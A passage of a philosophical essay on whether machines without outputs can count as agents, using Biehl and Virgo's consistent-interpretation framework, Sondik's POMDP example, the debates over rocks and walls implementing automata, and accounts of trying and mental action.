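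The model and the interpretation map together determine α. After input 1, action 1 always requires a next state of at most 0.25, whatever m was, and action 2 requires one of at least 0.6. The ranges don't overlap after input 2 either. Someone who knows the probabilities and can watch the machine's states and inputs can therefore tell which action the interpretation must assign at each step. If the machine starts at 0.1 and receives the inputs 1, 2, 2, 1, it goes through 0.228, 0.109, 0.637 and 0.660, and the modelled actions must be 1, 2, 1 and 2.

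The heating controller would have been a poorer example. We could read "heat" as certainty that the room is cool, combined with the action of heating it, and "off" as certainty that the room is warm, combined with the action of leaving it alone. But heating is then always paired with certainty that the room is cool, so no update depends on what the model implies about heating a warm room. In Sondik's machine, both hidden states almost always have some probability, so every number in the model affects some update.

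### Being wrong about one's influence

As with the coin counter, the model attributed to the sealed Sondik machine can be badly wrong. At m = 0.1, the model gives input 1 a probability of 0.412 under action 1 and 0.605 under action 2. If a fair coin determines the inputs, the true probability is 0.5 under either action. No run of inputs can correct this, because none of the model's hidden states allows for the possibility that the action has no effect on the input.

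We can construct a machine for which they do. Suppose a sealed machine alternates between two phases, which we read as pressing a button and leaving it alone, and receives an input that shows whether a lamp is lit. The hidden state is whether the button works. If it works, the lamp is lit 90% of the time when the machine presses and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the button is broken, the lamp is lit half the time regardless. The machine counts the agreements and disagreements between lamp and button. Each agreement should multiply the odds that the button works by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each disagreement by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

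If a coin controls the lamp, about half the steps will be disagreements. If the odds start even, then after five agreements and five disagreements they are about 165 to 1 that the button is broken. So we can consistently interpret this machine as finding out that its actions have no effect. It still has modelled actions, because the model includes a world in which the button works, and the counts are meaningful only in relation to what the machine was doing when the lamp lit.

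A sealed machine can therefore have modelled actions without having a false belief about its influence. Someone testing a dead light switch is in a fairly similar position, although she does move her hand.

### Adding a goal

In these interpretations, the machine has beliefs and modelled actions but no reason to prefer one action to another. Biehl and Virgo supply a reason by treating the machine as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with a hidden state.

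Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, presents Sondik's example as a marketing problem. A company doesn't know whether consumers prefer its brand, but it can see whether they buy. In each period it markets either a luxury or a standard version of its product. The luxury version costs more to market, can bring more profit, and increases preference for the brand, but consumers are more likely to buy the standard one. The company has to weigh immediate profit against the effect on future preferences, and it has to judge those preferences from sales. (Some of Hansen's probabilities differ from Biehl and Virgo's, so the story doesn't fit their numbers exactly.)

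A POMDP has hidden states, actions, inputs and a model κ of the kind already described, along with a reward r(h, a) for taking action a in hidden state h. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. With Hansen's discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one period later and 0.81 if two periods later.

The decision maker can't see the hidden state, but she doesn't need to remember every past action and input either. Hansen notes that the current belief, if she has updated it correctly, contains everything from the past that matters for choosing well. The best attainable value V*(b) of a belief b therefore satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

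V*(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(h) r(h, a) + γ Σ κ(h′, i | h, a) b(h) V*(b′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a and input i. The first sum runs over h, and the second over h, h′ and i. The optimal action, π*(b), maximizes the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next belief.

Any solution of this kind defines a machine whose states are the possible beliefs. The machine updates its state by Bayes' rule, with the optimal action filled in, and outputs that action. Biehl and Virgo think it is reasonable to interpret such a machine as a rational agent. They extend this interpretation to machines whose states only stand for beliefs, as a count of 2 can stand for a probability of 0.8.

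Their Definition 5 says that a Moore machine has a consistent interpretation as a solution to a POMDP if two conditions hold. The modelled actions must be the machine's real outputs, so that α = ω, and the interpretation must satisfy the consistency equation. The output must also be optimal for the belief assigned to the state:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

The rewards, like the hidden states, are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. Its outputs need to be optimal only according to the model. Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine *together with* the POMDP an agent. Under this proposal, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is an agent until someone has specified the decision problem it supposedly solves.

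### When the only output is silence

If we again treat a machine without outputs as one that can only stay silent, it can solve only decision problems with one action under Definition 5. Silence is that action, so it is optimal whatever the rewards are.

The coin counter shows that such a result means little. Its beliefs about the coin can be rich and correctly updated, and we can combine them with any reward we like, such as 1 whenever the coin is the heads-heavy one, or 1 whenever it isn't. The counter solves all of these problems equally well, and Definition 5 allows us to call each resulting pair an agent.

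Every machine has a trivial interpretation in which the hidden state can take only one value. A machine with a single output therefore always meets Definition 5, even if its states change at random. The definition does constrain machines with two or more outputs, because states that stand for the same belief must produce the same output.

If someone cuts the wire leading from the terminal of Sondik's machine but leaves the terminal in place, the machine still satisfies Definition 5 with the same two-action problem. If we delete the terminal from the model, the machine satisfies the definition only with one-action problems. The states and the update rule are the same in both cases, so it would be strange if having a substantive goal depended on an unused terminal.

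### Letting the action differ from the output

A variation on Definition 5, which Biehl and Virgo don't consider, avoids this result. It drops the requirement that the modelled actions are the machine's outputs. The interpretation must still satisfy the consistency equation, and the modelled action must still be optimal for the belief:

α(m) = π*(ψ(m))

The sealed Sondik machine then qualifies if the original one did. We keep the two hidden states, the two actions, the model and the rewards, and use the old output rule as α. The updates and the optimal action for each belief do not change. This works for any machine that meets Definition 5, so anyone who can solve a POMDP can make a sealed system that meets the variation.

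Biehl and Virgo take the result that the old output rule is optimal from Sondik. Their table lists the payoffs as rewards, but Sondik's paper is about minimising costs, so the numbers may be costs. This affects how we should describe the machine's goal, but not the belief updates, which don't use the payoffs.

The variation doesn't make the goal of a sealed machine completely arbitrary. Suppose we keep the model and claim that the machine's goal is to perform action 1 as often as possible. Action 1 would then be optimal at m = 0.5, and input 1 should take the machine from there to 0.152. Instead it goes to 0.648, as action 2 requires. So the machine's internal changes rule out that goal, even though no behaviour could. Some trivial goals are not ruled out, such as one that rewards both actions equally in every state, since every action is then optimal. But this is also true when the machine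 has real outputs.

Under Definition 5, an observer can check an interpretation from outside by comparing the output it predicts with what the terminal does. The variation does not allow this check, because the modelled action does not exist apart from the interpretation and the only evidence for it is how the states change.

### Real outputs and modelled actions

Whether a machine has real outputs and whether an interpretation gives it modelled actions are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

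| | Modelled actions | No modelled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Real outputs | Sondik's machine, connected to a process that its output influences | The coin counter with a display that someone reads |
| No real outputs | Sondik's machine with its output removed | The clock in a sealed box, read as tracking the sun |

A machine's row depends on how it is connected to its environment, and its column depends on the interpretation. We can therefore move a machine from the left column to the right without changing the machine, for instance by choosing the trivial interpretation, but no interpretation can move it from the bottom row to the top.

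A machine in the top left cell can have a false model of what it influences. If we connect Sondik's machine to a doorbell, it has real outputs, but the doorbell does not affect the hidden state in the model. The connected machine and the sealed one would then both have false models.

### Are modelled actions acts?

The best reason to say that the sealed machine acts is the role its modelled action plays in the update. The action changes what the machine should expect next without counting as evidence about what is already the case, which is how a rational agent treats her own interventions. Nothing in the sealed clock plays this role when we read it as tracking the sun. We can also explain the connected machine's move from 0.1 to 0.228 by saying that it chose action 1, which made hidden state 2 slightly more likely than hidden state 1, and then saw input 1. The same explanation fits the sealed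 machine, which makes the same move for the same internal reasons.

Virgo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a machine "might deserve the term agent instead of reasoner" if an interpretation included deliberate actions as well as beliefs. But they had in mind machines whose states might influence the external world, so their suggestion only weakly supports calling the sealed machine an agent.

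Biehl and Virgo let a machine have beliefs about a hidden state that doesn't exist, but this doesn't show that a machine can perform actions that have no effect. A false belief is still a belief, but there is no killing unless someone dies, however sure the would-be killer was. If we interpret a drawing as a map of an imaginary island, a line on it can represent a road that nobody has built. Similarly, α(m) can represent an influence on the hidden state even if there is no such influence.

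The navigator also differs from the sealed machine in an important way. When she gives an order into the blocked tube, she speaks as well as changing her chart, and she could have changed the chart without speaking. In Biehl and Virgo's definition, α is a function of the machine's state, so being in state 0.1 already amounts to "doing" action 1. A signal at the terminal accompanies that state in the connected machine, but in the sealed one nothing needs to happen that we could call the action, apart from the machine being in one state and then moving to another.

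Later work by some of the same researchers keeps actions closer to the machine's real behaviour. In the 2025 good regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues, the environment that a machine has beliefs about can be imaginary, but the action in the belief update is always the machine's actual readout. We therefore can't interpret a machine with only one possible readout, such as their doorstop, as choosing between two actions. McGregor and colleagues interpret only outward behaviour, so they can't distinguish one action from another in a sealed machine. Both papers show that one can attribute beliefs and goals to systems without accepting actions that exist only in an interpretation, though both have other aims and neither contains an argument that modelled actions aren't acts.

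The objection about killing applies to acts we define by their results, but less well to deciding. Someone can decide to leave by a door without knowing it is bricked up, and she has still made a decision. If modelled actions resemble anything people do, they resemble decisions of this sort. The sealed Sondik machine gives some support to this comparison, because its next state depends on which side of the threshold it is on, just as it should if the machine had settled on one action rather than the other. But a decision is normally something a person makes, and the consistency equation doesn't distinguish between making a decision and merely changing in the way that the beliefs of someone who had made it would change.

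## Whether such readings are too easy to find

Even very simple systems allow an interpretation with modelled actions, so finding one tells us less about a system than it would if few systems allowed one. An example is a clock that switches between two states, "tick" and "tock", every second and has no inputs or outputs.

We can interpret this clock as an agent that operates a lamp. In "tick" it is certain that the lamp is on, in "tock" it is certain that the lamp is off, and in both states its modelled action is to flip the lamp. In the model, flipping turns a lit lamp off and a dark lamp on. The clock's belief therefore changes every second as it should.

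We can also interpret the clock as a spectator with the same beliefs, except that the lamp flips by itself and the clock does nothing to it. This interpretation is equally consistent. Someone who interprets the clock as an agent might add that the lamp would stay as it was if the clock left it alone, but the clock never leaves it alone, so its states give no evidence for or against that claim.

### Turning agents into spectators

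We can turn any deterministic machine with modelled actions into a spectator. This matters because the clock may be too simple to be a fair test. The conversion works even for Sondik's machine, where the modelled action explained why two nearly equal beliefs led to very different updates. Biehl and Virgo don't discuss the conversion, but their consistency condition allows it.

Let f(i, m) be the state that the machine enters when it is in state m and receives input i. We start from a consistent interpretation with hidden states h, beliefs ψ, actions α and model κ, and change it as follows:

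1. We add a copy of the machine to the imagined world. A hidden state is now a pair (h, n), where n is the state of the copy.
2. The copy receives the same inputs as the machine and follows the same rule, so it goes from n to f(i, n).
3. The copy does whatever the machine used to do. The probability of going from (h, n) to (h′, n′) and producing input i is κ(h′, i | h, α(n)) if n′ = f(i, n), and 0 otherwise. This model has no actions.
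4. When the machine is in state m, it is certain that the copy is in m too. Its beliefs about h are the same as before.

To check consistency, suppose the machine is in m, receives i and moves to m′ = f(i, m). The old belief gives positive probability only to pairs in which the copy is in m. Bayes' rule therefore gives the pair (h′, m′) the probability

Σ κ(h′, i | h, α(m)) ψ(h | m) / Σ κ(g, i | h, α(m)) ψ(h | m)

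where the upper sum runs over h and the lower one over h and g. Every pair with the copy in some other state gets 0. The fraction is the one in the original consistency condition, so it equals ψ(h′ | m′). The machine should therefore be certain that the copy is in m′ and have the belief ψ(h′ | m′) about the rest of the world, which is what the new interpretation assigns to m′.

In effect, the conversion replaces the system's own action with the action of something it tracks perfectly. In Hansen's marketing story, the sealed Sondik machine was a company that chose between two versions of a product. After the conversion, it is an analyst who has no say in the company and watches a manager whose mind works exactly like her own. At 0.1 she knows that the manager will take action 1, and if input 1 follows, she moves to 0.228, just as the manager does.

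This weakens the best argument for calling the modelled action an act, because the copy's choice has the same role in the update. The machine already represents the copy's state, so the choice adds no information about the present, but it does affect what should happen next.

One could object that the copy is contrived. If a navigator claimed that her orders came from an invisible twin who always agreed with her, we would still think she gave them herself. But we can hear the navigator speak, whereas no such event in the sealed machine favours one description over the other.

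### A machine that tosses a coin

The conversion can fail if the machine contains a source of randomness. Suppose Sondik's machine instead chooses its modelled action by tossing a coin inside the box. Biehl and Virgo treat the action as a function of the machine's state, so the state must now store both the number m and the result of the toss. This machine no longer chooses the best action for Sondik's payoffs, but we can still ask whether its beliefs are consistent.

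Let it start at belief 0 with action 2 and receive input 2. Hidden state 2 becomes 1 with probability 0.4 under this action, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1

The coin then determines the action, which puts the machine in one of two states. Both have the belief 0.1, but one has action 1 and the other action 2. If input 1 comes next, the belief moves to 0.228 after action 1 and to 0.610 after action 2. The interpretation with actions is consistent throughout, because the two branches differ in what the machine did.

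Without actions, the belief after an update depends only on the old belief and the input. Both branches start from the same state and receive input 2, then input 1, so they must carry the same belief after each input. An interpretation without actions therefore can't distinguish the branch at 0.228 from the branch at 0.610, provided it gives these inputs a positive probability.

Adding a copy of the machine doesn't help, because the copy would need its own coin, and the machine would have to be certain how that coin landed without having received any signal about it.

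Randomness alone isn't enough, though. A sealed randomiser that picks 0 or 1 afresh every second can be interpreted as flipping a lamp when it picks 0 and leaving it alone when it picks 1, while always giving the lamp an even chance of being lit. This is consistent because flipping the lamp doesn't change an even chance. But the randomiser can be interpreted just as consistently as doing nothing and having no idea whether the lamp is lit. The coin in Sondik's machine matters because later beliefs depend on how it landed.

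The result also depends on where we draw the machine's boundary. If the coin lies outside it, the coin's results become inputs, the rest of the machine is deterministic, and we can add a copy that receives the same results. The conversion also works if the machine uses a pseudo-random number generator, since the generator's state is part of the machine's state. So modelled actions are indispensable here only if there is real randomness inside the boundary, and it seems odd that the case for saying that a machine acts should be stronger if it uses a coin than if it calculates every choice.

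### Rocks and walls

So far we have taken for granted which machine a physical object is, but philosophers of mind have worried that this, too, is a matter of interpretation. Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states). He meant this as an objection to the view that having a mind consists in running the right program, since a rock would then run that program too.

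*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out Putnam's proof. Putnam assumes that no ordinary object is ever in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from some natural clock is always changing it slightly. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Let s₁ be the set of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. These sets don't overlap. Define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

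Putnam's automaton is the two-state clock, except that it changes state every minute instead of every second. Interpretations of the automaton also apply to a rock that implements it, so we could say the rock has been switching a lamp on and off since noon. Curtis-Trudel (2024) remarks in *Computation in Context* that arguments of this kind use only the number of a system's states and ignore what its parts are like and how they interact.

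Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and repeated it in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He also argued that nobody could make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce certain physical effects, whereas a computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. On the definitions that require an effect on the environment, being an agent is like being a carburettor, while modelled actions are more like the 0s and 1s.

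Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock has only happened to go through the right sequence. A system implements an automaton only if it *would* go from A to B however it came to be in A, and the same must hold for every transition in the automaton's table, including those that never occur on a given run. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither A nor B. The wall almost certainly fails for the same reason.

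Searle had anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation, such as one requiring causal relations between program states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs Wordstar. He thought the deeper problem would remain, because 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass and always depend on someone who assigns them. Chalmers grants that an observer can choose among several descriptions of the same system, but holds that whether a given description fits is an objective matter.

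Curtis-Trudel borrows an example from Frege to show that such a choice can be harmless. A pile of playing cards is 52 if we count cards and 1 if we count packs, yet nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the question of how many cards there are has only one right answer. Biehl and Virgo's proposal has the same form, since they call a machine an agent only relative to a particular decision problem. But people usually have a reason to count cards rather than packs, and it is harder to find a reason to ask about a lamp that the clock flips rather than one that it watches.

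### Why sealed systems are the most exposed

Chalmers's condition does less to protect machines without inputs and outputs. He shows that it takes very little to meet it. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, by which he means any part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. A scratch on a rock could serve as a dial. Such an object implements every finite automaton without inputs:

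1. Choose an automaton and a starting state. With the dial at position 1, pair the successive states of the clock with the successive states of the automaton.
2. If this run never reaches some state of the automaton, start a new run from there with the dial at position 2.
3. Continue until every state of the automaton has a partner.

Every transition is now reliable, including the ones that don't occur, because the clock would have advanced in the same way whatever the dial's position. (Chalmers assumes that the clock never runs out of new states.) The proof works because an automaton without inputs has hardly any structure. Each state has only one successor, so the states form a few lines that end in loops.

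Inputs change this, because the same state can lead to different successors depending on the input. Outputs help too, because an object must produce the right ones. Even so, Chalmers finds that any object with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. His example is a device that always outputs 0. If it has a dial and records its inputs, it implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless of the result. He calls this counterintuitive.

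Sealed systems have no outputs, so the requirement to match outputs never rules anything out. Suppose a sealed recorder only stores the full list of its inputs. We can choose any decision problem with those inputs, any starting belief and any rule for choosing actions, then assign to each list the belief and action that a perfect reasoner following that rule would have reached after those inputs. When a new input arrives, the recorder moves to the longer list, and the belief assigned to that list is the correct update by construction. So we can consistently interpret the recorder, in Biehl and Virgo's sense, as solving Sondik's problem or steering a ship, although it only keeps a list and we do all the reasoning.

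The difference counter, which stores only heads minus tails, allows far fewer interpretations because it discards so much information. If allowing many rich interpretations is a sign of agency, then, awkwardly, a system that stores everything and uses none of it looks more like an agent than one that does something with its inputs.

Curtis-Trudel lists seven kinds of restriction that philosophers have proposed to avoid the conclusion that everything computes everything, and finds that none "has emerged as a clear victor". Four restrictions seem most relevant to sealed systems. The rock, the recorder, the clock and the cut Sondik machine show how much each restriction can exclude.

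### Requiring the right counterfactuals

Chalmers's condition excludes the rock and the wall. It also excludes a film of the cut Sondik machine running, because the film would show the same states even if the inputs had been different. Chalmers similarly says that a videotape of his own life could go through the same sequence of states without being a cognitive system.

The condition doesn't help to choose between interpretations of a machine that meets it. Biehl and Virgo already require consistency for every state and every possible transition, so their interpretations cover what the machine would have done as well as what it did. The clock would go from "tick" to "tock" however it got to "tick", and both the agent and the spectator interpretations imply this. The recorder also meets the condition.

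To exclude devices like the recorder, Chalmers uses *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states consist of several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the transitions must be correct for every combination of the parts' states. A device that met these requirements by recording everything would need each part to store the previous contents of all the others. With three parts, it would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that even this impossible device technically satisfies his definition, and thinks the definition needs a further condition.

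His solution matters for sealed systems because a combinatorial-state automaton needs no inputs or outputs. He uses it to answer the objection that a blind, deaf and paralysed person has a mind. Such a person's brain still has many parts that would affect each other differently if one of them were in a different state. A cut Sondik machine could pass a similar test if it had separate parts to store m, compare it with 0.1188 and compute the next state, while the two-state clock has no significant parts. But Biehl and Virgo's definition treats each of a machine's states as a single unit and places no requirement on the machine's parts.

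The drawback of the counterfactual condition is that it makes the present depend on things that never happen. Suppose the cut Sondik machine starts at 0.1, receives inputs 1 and 2, and goes to 0.228 and then to 0.109, using only two of its four formulas. If someone had removed the circuits for the other two formulas beforehand, the machine would have gone through the same states in the same way but would no longer have met the condition. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's similar worry about consciousness, that blocking an idle connection seems unlikely to change what someone experiences, but leaves it for another occasion. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that over a finite period every open system at least goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton does on one run. Anyone who thinks that acting happens at a particular time has some reason to side with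 Bishop, since the idle circuits contribute nothing to what happens then.

### Preferring simpler interpretations

The definition of "tick" for a rock would have to list a huge number of unrelated physical states, and the list would grow every minute. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes ranking rival interpretations by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces them. He also requires an interpretation to be right about what the object would have done in other circumstances. He judges a mapping's simplicity relative to the complexity of the machine it attributes to the object.

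The recorder does badly on this test because a mapping from its lists of inputs to the states of Sondik's machine has to contain all four of the machine's formulas, which makes the mapping about as complex as the machine itself. If a device stores m as a number, the mapping only has to read that number.

Simplicity also seems to distinguish agents from spectators sensibly. The clock counts as a spectator, because that interpretation leaves out the action and is slightly shorter. The cut Sondik machine counts as an agent, because interpreting it as a spectator requires a copy of the machine in the imagined world, which makes the interpretation longer.

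These differences are tiny. The instruction "add a copy of the machine and let it do everything" is the same for every deterministic machine, so a spectator interpretation is at most a fixed amount longer than the agent interpretation. Millhouse (2018), in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, notes that the length of a shortest program also depends, up to a constant, on the reference machine that runs it. Choosing a different reference machine could therefore reverse the ranking. The criterion can separate a real clock from a rock, because the difference there is enormous, but it can't reliably separate acting from watching.

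Simplicity is also not enough by itself, because the simplest interpretation of any machine is the trivial one, with a single possible hidden state. We also need some reason to want a richer interpretation. Millhouse's criterion makes implementation a matter of degree, which not everyone will accept. Ordinary computers also move data around in memory as they run, so the mapping from their circuits to their programs can be complicated even when nobody doubts what they are doing. Millhouse thinks critics exaggerate this complexity.

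### Asking what the machine is for

Virgo and colleagues left open the possibility of using a machine's design or evolutionary history to pick out one interpretation, and this could settle the case of the clock. Suppose one engineer builds the clock to control a lamp but never connects it, while another builds an identical clock to keep track of a lamp that flashes every other second. We could then call the first a disconnected controller and the second a tracking device. Similarly, there is a case for attributing the modelled actions to the cut Sondik machine if someone built it to choose between two real actions.

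This restriction excludes rocks and walls without any mathematics, and it excludes every unintended interpretation of the recorder. Biehl and Virgo deliberately omit it. They point out that their approach, unlike that of Kenton and colleagues, ignores how a machine came about.

History helps much less with systems that never had outputs. Natural selection can favour an internal state only through its effects on survival and reproduction, so it couldn't have selected states for steering a body in creatures that could never steer one. It could explain why a paralysed animal has states for moving its legs, but not why one of Strawson's Weather Watchers would have them. Appealing to a designer's intentions makes a reading too easy to find, because a designer can intend anything. If an engineer builds the two-state clock, seals it, and declares that it is flipping an imaginary lamp, her declaration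 hardly gives the clock the power to act.

The drawback is that events long before two identical machines were running can make one count as acting and the other not. An exact duplicate of the cut Sondik machine, assembled by chance, would have no modelled actions, even though it went through the same states for the same internal reasons. Anyone who disliked the idea that cutting an external wire could end an action will probably dislike this too.

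### Predicting internal states

A sealed system has no outward behaviour for Dennett's test, but we could still ask whether an interpretation helps predict its internal states. Curtis-Trudel explains why this matters for computation in general. If we know which pathfinding program a robot runs, we should be able to predict its route, but if it runs every pathfinding program at once, we can't predict anything.

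The clock fails this test under both interpretations. "It changes state every second" is already as simple as a prediction can be, and mentioning lamps doesn't improve it. The recorder also fails, because its next state is always the old list plus one entry, whatever problem we imagine it solving. The rock fails because we can construct the interpretation only after we know which states the rock went through, so the interpretation can't predict them.

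The cut Sondik machine does better. Its table has four formulas with four constants each, and under the interpretation all of them follow from eight probabilities and Bayes' rule. (Both descriptions also need the threshold.) So someone who had seen only a few transitions might learn the rest faster if she thought of the machine as updating beliefs in light of its actions. The goal helps less, because she would need four payoffs and a discount factor to derive a single number, the threshold of 0.1188. A goal might be worth including for a larger machine, where she could derive many thresholds from the same few payoffs.

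For deterministic machines, however, predictive gain can't show that a system acts rather than watches, because the conversion leaves every prediction about the machine's states unchanged. But for the machine with the internal coin, an interpretation with actions can link the two results of the toss to the later states 0.228 and 0.610, while one without actions must assign both states the same belief. If predictive gain is the reason to take an interpretation seriously, the case for modelled actions is strongest for this machine.

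The test is also hard to carry out on a sealed system, because an instrument that reported its internal states would give it an output. Someone outside could instead calculate the states from the wiring diagram and a record of the inputs, but then the interpretation would save her some effort at most. The best she can do is test her predictions on an identical unsealed machine and assume that the sealed one works the same way.

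## Trying, thinking and dreaming without moving

Von Wright allows that someone may have tried to open a window that stayed shut. Some philosophers think that trying is already a way of acting, even if nothing moves. Their standard example is a patient whom the French physician Landry described in an 1855 report, which William James quotes in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The patient had lost the feeling of his own movements. With his eyes closed, he could not tell how far he had moved a leg, or whether he had moved it at all. When he set out to move a limb and Landry stopped him, he didn't notice, and supposed "the limb to have taken the position he intended to give it".

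Philosophers usually tell the story about an arm. The patient closes his eyes, the doctor holds the numb arm down and asks him to raise it, and he is astonished afterwards to find it where it was. The argument that he nevertheless acted has three premises:

1. The patient tried to raise his arm.
2. Trying to do something is itself something one does.
3. The arm did not move.

So the patient did something, although no movement followed.

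### Did he try, and did nothing move?

The patient understood the request, meant to comply, and thought he had. Saying only that he wanted to raise his arm would be too weak, since that is also true of someone who is waiting for a better moment to do it. Brian O'Shaughnessy supports the first premise by imagining an onlooker who suspects that the arm won't rise and says only that the man will try. If the doctor then lets go and the arm rises, the onlooker was still right that the man would try. O'Shaughnessy concludes that people try whenever they act intentionally, though they don't mention trying when success is certain.

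The third premise is true, but the patient's case shows at most that someone can act without moving a limb. The doctor had to hold the arm down, presumably because the muscles were pulling, and he could feel the pull. So the patient did have an output, the pressure on the doctor's hand.

A paralysed person is a better test. James quotes the neurologist Charlton Bastian, who says that a man whose legs are completely paralysed feels only "utter powerlessness" when he wills to move them. Bastian calls this volition "a mere mental act", without the feeling of spent energy that comes with using muscles. But James also says that we *will* what we believe is in our power and merely *wish* for what we believe is not. By this standard, Landry's patient willed to raise his arm because he didn't know that the doctor was holding it, much as the man in Locke's locked room stayed willingly because he didn't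 know about the lock. A man who knows that his legs are paralysed could only wish to move them. This seems too strict, since a doctor can ask him to try anyway, and he can do more in response than hope that his legs will move.

### Is trying something one does?

Hugh McCann holds that a paralysed person who tries to move performs a *volition*, a mental act that is also at the core of every bodily act. One point in favour of this view is that people can start trying when asked, give up when they get tired of it, and have reasons for doing either, whereas a cramp just happens to them.

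In a 1980 book, Jennifer Hornsby identifies each action with a trying. On her account, when a woman raises her arm, there is a single event, her trying, which makes the arm go up, and we call it "raising her arm" because of that effect. Landry's patient would then have produced the same kind of event without the usual effect. But Hornsby counts as actions only the tryings that make the body move. To conclude from her account that the patient acted, one has to add that a trying is still something one does when its effect is missing.

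David-Hillel Ruben denies that trying is a separate event. He thinks "he tried to raise his arm" is true because of a conditional, roughly that the patient would have raised his arm if nothing had prevented him. Similarly, a vase wrapped in foam is fragile because it would break if someone unwrapped and dropped it, even if nothing is happening to it now. If Ruben is right, the first premise can be true even though the patient did nothing.

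One can object that something must have made the conditional true. A minute before the doctor's request, the patient would not have raised his arm even if it had been free, so something changed in him. Ruben can accept that the patient heard the request, formed an intention, and sent signals down his nerves, but deny that any of this has to be an event of *trying*. The disagreement is then whether the change was something the patient did or something that went on in him, and the conditional is compatible with both.

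We also can't use the conditional to identify agents, because too many things satisfy it. The heating controller with the cut wire would have warmed the room if nobody had cut the wire, but few people would say that it is trying to warm the room. Ruben's account explains what it means for an agent to try, so we can apply it only to something we already regard as an agent.

The patient is convinced that he did something, but this is weak evidence that he did. He is also convinced that his arm went up, and James explains that illusion without any perception of an inner deed. Many psychologists of his time believed in a "feeling of innervation", a sensation of the current that leaves the brain for the muscles, and one of them, Sternberg, took illusions like this one as proof. James denied that there was such a feeling. He thought that sensations of movement have followed the will to move so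 regularly that we imagine them vividly when nothing contradicts them. For example, people who bite on hard rubber with their back teeth feel their front teeth approach each other, although the rubber prevents this. On this view, the patient's conviction comes from all the times when his arm did move.

Later experiments also suggest that people are poor judges of what they have done. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, describes one by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which two people jointly moved a cursor around a screen with about 50 pictured objects. One was secretly working for the experimenters and forced some of the stops. The other rated a forced stop as more intended if she had heard the object's name through headphones shortly before. If people can feel that they meant to do what someone else did, a paralysed person's feeling of having acted is weak evidence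 that they did act.

### Calculating and deciding

Someone lying still with her eyes shut can divide 1216 by 8 in her head, working digit by digit until she reaches 152. If this is an action, people can act without moving or even trying to move.

Christopher Peacocke holds that much conscious thought consists of actions, including deciding, judging, calculating, reasoning and trying. His main reason is that these events, like bodily actions, can happen because the person tries to bring them about. A tune that keeps running through someone's head is not her action, but it is if she goes through it silently to recall the words of the second verse.

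Alfred Mele distinguishes trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. In an example of Mele's that Seli cites, Mele tries to recall what he had for dinner on a certain day. He silently asks himself what else he did that day, hoping that the memory will come. He asks the question on purpose, even if the remembering then happens to him.

In *Mental ballistics*, Galen Strawson (2003) argues that nearly all thinking is like remembering. As Seli reports his view, we can set our minds to a problem, concentrate, and keep our attention from wandering. These are actions, but they only prepare us for the thought, and then we wait for something to come to mind. If I set out to imagine a spangled pink elephant, I have to start from some description of it, but the image then arrives by a process I don't control. Strawson also describes resolving to think something, without yet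 knowing what, and finding himself thinking about swifts living their lives on the wing. He treats decisions the same way, since we can concentrate on what to do but have to wait for the decision.

Seli considers several things Strawson might mean when he says that we lack control over our thoughts. One is that we don't know beforehand exactly what we are going to think. But someone dividing 1216 by 8 would have no reason to do the division if she already knew that the answer was 152. She does know what kind of thought she is after, which is the answer to that sum. The same point applies to deciding, since a person can intend to decide which route to take without already intending to take a particular one.

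Another possibility is that we produce our thoughts only *indirectly*, by starting a process that produces them. Seli accepts that this is often true, but thinks requiring direct control is unreasonable. He argues that Strawson's own examples of mental action would fail the requirement. Many ordinary bodily actions would probably fail it too. Nobody directly controls the nerve signals and muscle fibres that raise an arm, and according to James, a practised marksman thinks only of the target.

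Strawson also appeals to what thinking feels like to him. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about mental action have shaped this feeling, and cites an experiment by Margaret Lynn and colleagues. Some participants read essays arguing against free will, and the rest read only general texts about consciousness. People usually perceive the interval between a voluntary movement and its effect as shorter than it is, but this tendency was weaker in those who had read the arguments against free will. The experiment involved bodily movements, so it supports Seli's suspicion only indirectly. The same suspicion applies to Peacocke's side, since people who believe in mental action may feel more active than they are.

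Strawson and Peacocke disagree about how much of our thinking is action, but they agree that action doesn't require movement. Strawson counts setting one's mind to a problem as an action, though it needs no output. Both also distinguish something the thinker does from what follows it. This distinction is hard to find in Sondik's machine. Each of its states follows from the previous state and the input by one of four formulas, and nothing in the formulas corresponds to starting on a problem as opposed to receiving the answer.

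### Following commands in a brain scanner

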